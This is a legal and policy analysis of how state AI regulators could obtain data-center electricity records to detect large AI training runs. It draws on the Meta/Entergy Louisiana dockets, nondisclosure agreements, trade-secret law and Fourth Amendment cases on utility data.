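FERC has not updated its CEII rule since 2016, according to the June 2026 petition. The petitioners want FERC to hold a conference and then write stricter standard agreements for anyone who receives sensitive grid data, including a requirement that recipients prove they follow specific security practices. They expect data center growth to bring more requests. New York's grid operator alone has recently handled between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year. FERC appears not to have acted on the petition by early December.

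The petition would leave FERC's definition of CEII unchanged, and it accepts that researchers need timely access. Its most important proposal for an AI overseer is that people should apply to the grid operator or utility before applying to FERC. A state AI office would then first have to explain its interest in a data center to a company that may supply the data center's power.

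## Meta in Louisiana: a utility case under nondisclosure agreements

Meta is building an AI campus called Hyperion in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta and the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, have kept the data center's records secret, mainly for business reasons. Entergy needed approval from the Louisiana Public Service Commission to build gas plants to supply the campus. The commission's case files, called dockets, contain a great deal about Hyperion, but the public versions omit its electricity demand.

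### The first three gas plants

On October 30, 2024, Entergy applied in docket U-37425 to build three 754 MW plants, 2,262 MW in total, for a single customer, Laidley LLC. Laidley was formed in March 2024, two months after Entergy began talks with the customer's representatives, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Peremptory Exception and Motion to Declare Laidley, LLC and Meta Platforms, LLC* (2025). Meta announced the campus in December 2024, and by March 2025 the two groups were publicly citing Entergy testimony that Laidley was a Meta subsidiary.

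Neither Meta nor Laidley took part directly in the case, News From The States reported. The two groups asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to make both companies join, because Entergy could not answer basic questions about its customer. Entergy had no studies supporting the amount of power Laidley wanted and did not know why Laidley had revised it. Entergy also refused to name the people it had negotiated with. The commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* concerns the judge's ruling that a need for information did not justify forcing the companies to join.

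The commission's staff and the other parties sent Entergy more than 1,400 written questions, counting subparts, according to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). Entergy then settled with the staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. The commission approved the settlement on August 20, 2025, as reported in S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

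The table sorts the main facts by whether and how they became public. It draws partly on *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (Kunkel, 2025), by an energy consultant who testified for the two groups.

| Subject | In Entergy's filing | In later testimony and answers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Laidley LLC | Laidley's formation date; start of the talks | Negotiators' names |
| Demand | Three plants totaling 2,262 MW | Laidley asked for more power after the filing | Demand in megawatts; share of Entergy's total |
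| Timing | Two plants due in December 2028, one in December 2029 | Location of the third plant | Schedule for reaching full demand |
| Contract | 15-year term | Up to three 5-year extensions; renegotiation for the larger load | Many of the financial terms |

Kunkel's public testimony even omits the words that compare the campus with Entergy's other large customers.

The settlement also requires Entergy to report Laidley's electricity usage, demand and bills to the commission's staff every year, and bars the staff from sharing them with "any other party". Entergy must also monitor power quality at the substation serving the campus and describe any material problems in annual reports filed in the docket. Large power swings from AI training could appear in those reports, but only if they caused trouble on the grid.

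Earthjustice, which represents the two groups, found that a new company called Beignet Investor became Laidley's parent after the vote. Meta registered Beignet Investor in Delaware on the day the commission approved the plants. Private equity investors own 80% of the data center's holding company. An overseer who started from the name on the utility contract would therefore have to trace several companies to reach Meta. In February 2026 the commission declined to investigate the financing, according to Reuters' *Louisiana utility regulator denies request for probe of Meta data center deal* (2026).

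### Who may read the sealed version

A protective order lets the parties in a case use secret documents without publishing them. Readers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Entergy used two labels in this case:

- "Highly Sensitive Protected Material" is open to the representatives of each party who have signed the agreement.
- "Attorney's Eyes Only" is a stricter label. Such labels usually limit access to a party's lawyers and the outside experts they hire, which keeps documents away from the party's own staff.

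The advocacy groups' representatives could read Entergy's full contract with Laidley, but only under the stricter label. They could use it to prepare testimony, question witnesses and argue their case. Whenever they relied on it in a filing, they had to submit a sealed version of that filing for the commission and a redacted one for the public. The groups also filed two exhibits under seal as CEII.

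Protective orders normally forbid any use of the documents outside the case and require readers to return or destroy them afterward. If an expert for the groups saw in the sealed schedule that the campus would have 300 MW by a certain month, the expert could tell the commission but not an AI regulator. The regulator could ask to join the case, but it would have to sign the same agreement and would still need separate authority to use the figure in an investigation. It could also ask the judge to remove the confidential label from a particular document.

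### Seven more plants and a subpoena

Entergy filed a second application on March 25, 2026, in docket U-37882. Its newspaper notice, Entergy Louisiana's *Filing notice* (2026), mentions only "a new customer proposing to site a facility in northeast Louisiana". The docket contains far more detail. *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (Burgess, 2026), by an expert for the same two groups, identifies the customer as Evest LLC, a wholly owned Meta subsidiary with a 20-year contract. Entergy wants to build seven more gas plants totaling about 5.3 GW.

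This time the groups sought a subpoena for Meta's own records. On July 10, 2026, an administrative law judge ordered Meta to produce evidence supporting its claims about investment, permanent jobs and its electricity needs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Transparency Win* (2026). She denied the groups' requests for information on load variability and Meta's assets, and for messages between Meta and Entergy about their sustainability agreement. The load variability data would probably have been the most useful to an overseer of AI training, because regular power swings can indicate a training run.

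Meta argued that the subpoenaed records were irrelevant and could reveal proprietary information, according to WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026). On August 4, the judge refused to cancel the subpoena, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Judge Rejects Meta’s Attempt to Dodge Accountability* (2026). Eight days later, the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to reverse her ruling and vacate the subpoena, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 12, 2026 Open Session* (2026). Davante Lewis, the only commissioner to vote no, accused his colleagues of making exceptions to their rules whenever it helped Entergy and Meta.

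The vote shows a practical limit on relying on utility commissions for information, because a commission with the power to demand a company's records may choose not to use it, especially when state leaders want the investment. The commissioners were due to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026. Opponents have asked a judge to stop that vote because, they say, the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

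### Estimating the redacted demand

An analyst can estimate the campus's demand from the gas plants' published capacity. The last column below assumes that Entergy sized the plants to cover the campus's demand with 10% to spare.

| Due date | Plants added | Total capacity | Estimated demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | 2 | 1,508 MW | 1,370 MW |
| December 2029 | 1 | 2,262 MW | 2,060 MW |
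| March 2030 | 2 | 3,770 MW | 3,430 MW |
| October 2030 | 2 | 5,278 MW | 4,800 MW |
| December 2030 | 2 | 6,786 MW | 6,170 MW |
| June 2031 | 1 | 7,540 MW | 6,850 MW |

In January 2025, while the figure in the docket was sealed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted that the campus would use more than 2 GW. The estimate for the first three plants is consistent with his figure.

The seven gas plants would support about 4.8 GW for the expansion alone. Entergy also plans three battery projects. Burgess's public testimony appears to omit their combined capacity in one place, but a table two pages later lists them at 200, 200 and 360 MW. If the batteries counted in full, the expansion could support about 5.5 GW. WRKF's report describes the request as more than 5 GW, which is between the two estimates.

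These estimates could still be wrong by hundreds of megawatts, because Entergy can buy power from other companies and treats the new plants as resources for all its customers. But an error of that size hardly affects whether the campus could train a frontier model. In the earlier starting case, with H100-class chips, a 2,060 MW site would perform 10^26 operations in under three days. A site half that size would take less than six days.

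The missing start date matters more. A campus with only 100 MW could perform 10^26 operations in 58 days, without waiting for the first gas plants to open. Entergy planned temporary transmission facilities to supply power for construction and equipment testing. An analyst who used December 2028 as the earliest date for a large training run could easily be too late. For the expansion, Burgess gives September 2031 as the date of full demand, but the public version omits the date when power for testing begins.

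The docket also helps locate the equipment. The settlement describes six customer substations on the site, connected by eight 230 kV lines. If the first 2,060 MW were divided equally, each substation would supply about 343 MW. An analyst could match the substations to buildings in satellite images to estimate which parts of the campus were likely to have power.

### Nondisclosure agreements before the docket opens

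Much of the secrecy around a data center begins before a utility files anything. A developer or its consultant usually approaches a state or local economic development agency using a code name for the project. Officials sign a nondisclosure agreement covering details such as the company's name and the project's size. The utility may sign a separate agreement before it studies the connection.

In Louisiana, 77% of state senators (about 30 of 39) signed nondisclosure agreements about the Meta project at the request of the state's economic development agency, according to WBRZ's *Public Service Commission votes to keep Meta's records concealed*. The laws these senators pass could affect the project.

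Code names make public records harder to search. In Arizona, Pima County officials discussed a proposed data center near Tucson as "Project Blue". In 2025 the news organization Arizona Luminaria used a county memo to identify the intended user as Amazon Web Services. The memo had been in the county's files since 2023, but someone searching for Amazon's other data center applications might not have found the project.

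The best-known count of these agreements comes from Virginia. In 2025, Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his coauthor Newby used public-records requests to examine 31 localities with existing or proposed data centers. They found that 25 of them, about 80%, had signed nondisclosure agreements.

The result is good evidence that the practice is common in Virginia, but it does not show what share of projects the agreements cover. A county that signed one agreement for ten data centers counts the same as a county that signed ten agreements. More than 25 localities may have agreements, since some could have failed to find or release theirs. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so its officials may be more used to signing such agreements than officials elsewhere.

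### Why developers want them

Developers have several reasons for secrecy. Landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a large technology company is buying, and rival developers may try to secure the same power. A company comparing several states may also want to hide each state's offer from the others. When the advocacy groups asked about its early meetings, Entergy answered that confidential talks with potential customers are "usually essential" to Louisiana's economic development.

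Some of these reasons for secrecy are temporary. Once the developer owns the land, disclosure can't raise the purchase price, and once it has signed its power contract, rivals can't take that capacity. The demand schedule stays sensitive for longer, because competitors could use it to predict when new chips will start running. But a developer could keep the schedule secret without hiding its own name or the site's approximate size.

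### What an agreement cannot do

A nondisclosure agreement is a contract, so it binds only those who sign it. A county can't use one to exempt itself from the state's public-records law, and a utility can't use one to refuse a valid subpoena. Many agreements include a clause that permits disclosure when the law requires it, though the signer must often notify the developer first.

That warning gives the developer time to object on other grounds. If a state AI office subpoenaed a utility's file on a data center, the developer could ask a court to block or narrow the subpoena, arguing that the records were irrelevant or contained trade secrets. The court might then require the utility to hand over the file under a protective order. Meta made both arguments in Louisiana and did not need to rely on a nondisclosure agreement.

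Trade secret law often protects the same information as the agreement. Under the definition most states use, information is a trade secret if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A signed nondisclosure agreement is evidence of those efforts. To show economic value, which the agreement doesn't prove, a developer can argue that competitors would benefit from knowing its power costs or construction schedule.

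A nondisclosure agreement can't override public-records law, but it may help records qualify for an exemption, because some exemptions depend partly on a promise of confidentiality. Virginia's public-records law exempts proprietary records that a business voluntarily gives a public body for economic development under such a promise. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court similarly held that a federal agency can withhold commercial information at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

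A dispute over Google's water use in The Dalles, Oregon, shows how a trade secret claim can delay disclosure. In 2021 *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water Google's data centers used. The city refused, calling the figures a trade secret. The county's district attorney, who decides such disputes in Oregon, ordered the city to release them. The city then sued the newspaper to block the order, and Google agreed to pay the city's legal costs. In December 2022 the city settled and released ten years of figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

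Because the city settled, the court never decided whether a data center's total water use was a trade secret, and the same question could arise over its electricity use. The newspaper also waited more than a year for the records, and a developer can finish a training run in much less time.

### Bills to limit the agreements

Some state legislators have tried to restrict the agreements. Florida's Senate Bill 484, as introduced for the 2026 session, would bar government agencies from signing agreements that stop them from telling the public about a proposed data center. In Michigan, House Bill 4052, introduced in 2025, would stop legislators from signing nondisclosure agreements related to their official duties. The Michigan bill would have prevented what happened in Louisiana's senate, but mayors and county officials could still sign.

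A ban like Florida's would let officials name a developer and discuss its plans much earlier. It would leave trade-secret exemptions in place, so an agency could still black out a demand figure when someone requested the file. A ban that covers only government agencies also would not apply to an investor-owned utility such as Entergy, which holds the most detailed records of a site's power use.

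## Naperville and Golden Valley: constitutional limits on access to usage data

Meta resisted a subpoena in Louisiana by arguing that the requested records were irrelevant and proprietary. A company can also invoke the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Courts ask whether officials carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. The two leading appeals court decisions on electricity records concern homes, which the Amendment protects most strongly. A data center operator should therefore expect less protection than the customers in those cases.

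### Naperville's smart meters

In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit considered smart meters installed by a Chicago suburb that owns its electric utility. With help from an $11 million federal grant, Naperville replaced residents' old meters, which gave one total a month, with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. The city kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but it collected the same data, and the city was their only electricity supplier.

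A residents' group sued, claiming that the readings showed when people were home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used, because a refrigerator draws power in a different pattern from a television or a grow light. The case never reached trial, so the judges had to accept these claims as true. Their decision therefore does not establish how much 15-minute readings reveal.

The judges held that collecting the readings was a search. They relied on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police searched a house when they pointed a thermal camera at it from outside to look for heat from marijuana lamps. The judges considered the meter data at least as revealing, even though someone had to draw inferences from them.

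*Kyllo* has an exception for technology in general public use, and the judges thought smart meters were not yet common enough to qualify. The law professor Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, pointed out that the ruling may last only until they become common enough. By 2022 about seven in ten American electricity meters were smart meters, but utilities, not the general public, operate them, so the exception may still not apply.

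The Seventh Circuit still found the search reasonable. Utility staff, not police, collected the data, and nobody entered a home. The city had also promised not to give the data to outsiders without a warrant or court order. Smart meters let the city restore power faster, charge less at off-peak times and send out fewer meter readers. The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often, or if police or other officials outside the utility could get them more easily. An AI regulator that wanted frequent readings from a city utility would raise both concerns.

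### Golden Valley's customer records

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012) is more useful to a regulator because it involves an agency seeking records from a separate utility. Golden Valley is a cooperative with about 44,000 meters in the interior of Alaska. In late 2010, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspected that people at three addresses were making or selling drugs. It sent the cooperative an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that an agency issues without first going to a judge. The DEA wanted records of more than 14 months of electricity use and the customers' names and payment details.

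Golden Valley refused, citing its policy of protecting members' privacy. When a district court ordered it to comply, Golden Valley handed over the records, then appealed and lost. According to the Ninth Circuit, a court should enforce such a subpoena if Congress has authorized the investigation, the agency has followed the required procedures, and the demand is relevant and not too broad. The agency doesn't need probable cause, the level of evidence a judge requires for a search warrant. Relevance is easy to show, because the records only have to help the investigation, even if they do so by clearing the suspect.

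A utility has a better chance against a subpoena that doesn't identify whose records it seeks. In an earlier case, *Peters v. United States*, immigration officials demanded records on any undocumented immigrants at a labor camp where 150 families lived. The same court quashed that subpoena because Congress had not authorized the agency to demand records about unknown people, but it found the DEA's three addresses in *Golden Valley* specific enough.

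The judges also wrote that a company's guarantee of confidentiality to its customers could sometimes justify resisting a subpoena, but Golden Valley had shown only a policy, not an agreement. A utility that had signed a nondisclosure agreement with a data center might have a stronger argument. It would probably still lose, since otherwise any company could keep its records from investigators by signing a contract with its supplier.

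### How *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* narrowed the third-party rule

Golden Valley also lost because the records were its own business records. Under the third-party doctrine, people have little constitutional protection for information they gave to a business. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court traced the rule to two cases from the 1970s, one about a bank's records of a customer's checks and the other about the numbers a telephone customer dialed. In both, the customer voluntarily gave the information to the company and so took the risk that the company would pass it on.

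In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the rule to a week of location records from a phone company. Such records reveal far more than checks or dialed numbers do. People also can't avoid creating them, because modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

*Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, extended this protection. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on phones within 150 meters of the building. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining two hours of Okello Chatrie's data was a search. The five-justice majority held that obtaining data for even a short period counts as a search, and that Chatrie's choice to turn on the tracking did not matter. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

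The ruling should help households. The Seventh Circuit had already doubted that people accept constant monitoring just by having electricity at home. A customer in the same position as Golden Valley's members would have a stronger argument today, especially if the subpoena asked for 15-minute readings.

A data center would benefit less. It can't run without electricity either, so it could argue that it doesn't share its usage voluntarily. But its meter readings don't show when a person visits a doctor or goes to church, and *Chatrie* did not overrule the bank records case. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the Supreme Court had given no clear way to tell which other records are now protected. Lower courts may disagree about electricity data for years.

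Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself, agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have asked whether the data were Chatrie's own property. He noted that Google's terms called the data the user's information and let users edit or delete it. A data center in Texas could make a similar argument, because a state law on retail competition gives customers ownership of their meter data, and ERCOT takes the same view of the customer information it holds. The comparison is imperfect because a data center can't delete its utility's meter readings.

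### What protection a company has

Companies have weaker Fourth Amendment rights than individuals, as the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which also supplied part of the test in the Golden Valley case. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed the EPA to photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant from an airplane without a warrant. A data center operator that relied on *Kyllo*, which involved a thermal camera aimed at a house, would have to explain why metering an industrial site is more like that search than like photographing a factory from the air.

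*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is more helpful to businesses. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show records on demand 5–4, holding that the owner must have a chance to seek review by a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

An administrative subpoena meets this requirement because the agency has to go to court if the recipient refuses. A state could therefore let AI inspectors subpoena a utility's records, but probably couldn't let them fine the utility on the spot for refusing.

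In *Patel*, the right to a review belonged to the hotel that kept the records, not to its guests. If an AI office subpoenas a utility, the utility can likewise ask for a review, but the data center may have no constitutional right even to be notified. For notice, it would have to rely on a clause in its contract or on a state rule. The utility might not contest the subpoena on the data center's behalf, although Golden Valley did so for its members.

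Inspectors can skip this review in a few closely regulated industries. In *Patel* the Court recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they need licenses and must follow many rules. Alito's dissent in *Chatrie* cites the junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), so the exception is still in use.

A government lawyer could argue that training frontier AI is dangerous enough to belong on the list of closely regulated industries. Data center companies would answer that current state AI laws mainly require developers to publish and report information, and that building codes and air permits apply to businesses of all kinds. The companies have the better argument today. A licensing law for large training sites would strengthen the government's case, but *Burger* would still require the law to limit what inspectors could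 examine and when.

### Sacramento and the state rules on customer data

The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a private utility from volunteering its records, and its requirements for subpoenas are fairly easy to meet. State law can be stricter, as the Sacramento Municipal Utility District found. According to the digital rights group EFF, which represents the customers who sued, the utility spent more than a decade helping police search thousands of residents' smart meter data for signs of cannabis growing.

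A judge ruled against the utility on November 20, 2025. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), issued on January 8, found that the utility had violated section 8381 of California's Public Utilities Code, which requires publicly owned utilities to keep customers' usage confidential. The utility had regularly given police the names, addresses and electricity use of customers in whole zip codes. Police requested the data on a form drafted by the utility and preprinted with a statement about an "ongoing investigation." The court ordered the utility to stop releasing data by zip code unless an investigation was actually ongoing.

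The customers lost their claim under the California constitution and all their claims against the city and its police chief, so they won only under the statute. The ruling came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. The utility can still answer a specific request in a real investigation.

Section 8381 protects "customers" and isn't limited to households, so it probably covers the data centers that Santa Clara's city utility supplies. Other states' rules also tend to cover businesses:

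| State | Main rule | Does it protect businesses? |
|---|---|---|
| California, large private utilities | Smart meter data are confidential; the customer normally gets seven days to contest a subpoena | Yes, the rules name nonresidential customers |
| Texas, areas with retail competition | Meter data belong to the customer | Yes |
| Washington, publicly owned utilities | Police must state in writing that they suspect a particular person of a crime | Probably, if "person" includes companies |
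| Colorado | Utilities generally need consent to release a customer's data; a published total normally needs at least 15 customers, none using more than 15% | Yes |

Colorado's limit on published totals would hide most AI campuses, since a campus is likely to use more than 15% of the electricity in any local total that includes it. The other rules mostly affect procedure. California's, for example, allow disclosures that another law requires, so a valid subpoena could still obtain the data, but the data center would learn about the subpoena in time to object.

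California's public-records law also lets a city utility share usage data with another government agency that needs the data for its official duties. A state AI office could try to use this provision instead of a subpoena. After the Sacramento ruling, a cautious utility would probably ask which site the office was investigating and why.

### A year of monthly totals for one site

If a state AI office with the power to issue subpoenas under a frontier-model law asked a private utility for 12 monthly electricity totals for one named data center, it would have a strong case. The DEA obtained more than a year of records for three homes, and a data center has a weaker claim to privacy than a household. The totals could also clear the site if they and any on-site generation added up to less than the 28 GWh minimum for 10^26 operations.

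The data center could object that a higher total would not prove it had trained a model, but the relevance test is too lenient for that objection to succeed. It could also object that competitors would learn how fast it was growing, but a protective order would deal with that.

The best objection to a request for usage totals is that the office lacks authority, because the state AI laws regulate developers and the utility's customer may be a landlord rather than a developer. The office would have to connect the site to a developer it regulates and show that its subpoena power extends to other companies' records. If it did both, it would probably get the totals.

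### Live synchrophasor data for one site

A live feed of synchrophasor readings from the same site, at 30 readings a second, would give the office about 2.6 million a day, compared with 96 from each meter in Naperville. The company could cite the Seventh Circuit's warning about shorter intervals and argue that the government would be watching its operations around the clock.

It could also object that a subpoena normally covers records that already exist. The law behind the DEA's subpoena, for instance, covers books, papers and documents. With a permanent feed, the office would be collecting readings taken after it issued the subpoena. The utility could ask for a review at the start, but the feed might continue long after the reason for it had gone.

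The office would answer that the readings describe machines, not people. The utility may already monitor the site this way to protect the grid, and the readings do not contain the model or its training data. The office probably has the better constitutional argument, because the judges in Naperville were concerned about life inside the home. But it would probably still lose unless the legislature had clearly authorized continuous monitoring.

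California's utility commission goes further for smart meters, telling the large private utilities to treat a request for real-time data like a wiretap unless a court directs otherwise. Synchrophasors probably fall outside that rule because they aren't part of the smart meter system, but the data center's lawyers would certainly cite it.

The office could avoid most of these problems by asking for stored readings from a specific two-week period, if the utility had the right instrument at the site and hadn't deleted the data. That request would be much closer to the one in the Golden Valley case.

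### A search of every customer's records

The office might also want all of the utility's customer records to look for unreported training sites. The customers would have the stronger case against that request. The subpoena would name no one, like the one in *Peters*, and nearly all the records would come from homes. If it covered 15-minute readings, a court could call it a search of every house in the area, without the safeguards that made Naperville's program reasonable. If the office repeated the request every few months, it would also resemble the practice that the Sacramento County Superior Court stopped.

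The office could answer these objections by requesting only the names of customers that averaged more than 20 MW in any month, which the utility could find by searching its own records. That is as much electricity as about 16,000 American homes use, so no household would be on the list. *Morton Salt* would also help because it allows an agency to investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

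The list would still include steel mills and other large users that had done nothing suspicious. A court that followed *Peters* would look for a statute that allowed the office to search for unknown customers. Congress has passed such a statute for taxes. It lets the Internal Revenue Service demand records about unnamed taxpayers, but a judge must first find that they belong to an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis for believing they may have broken the tax laws, and that the information is not readily available elsewhere. An AI office would struggle to meet the second condition, because using a lot of electricity is not a sign of breaking an AI law.

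A legislature could avoid that difficulty by requiring utilities to routinely report every customer above 20 MW, so that the office would not have to suspect anyone. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a similar duty, rejecting banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to a rule that they report cash transactions of more than $10,000.
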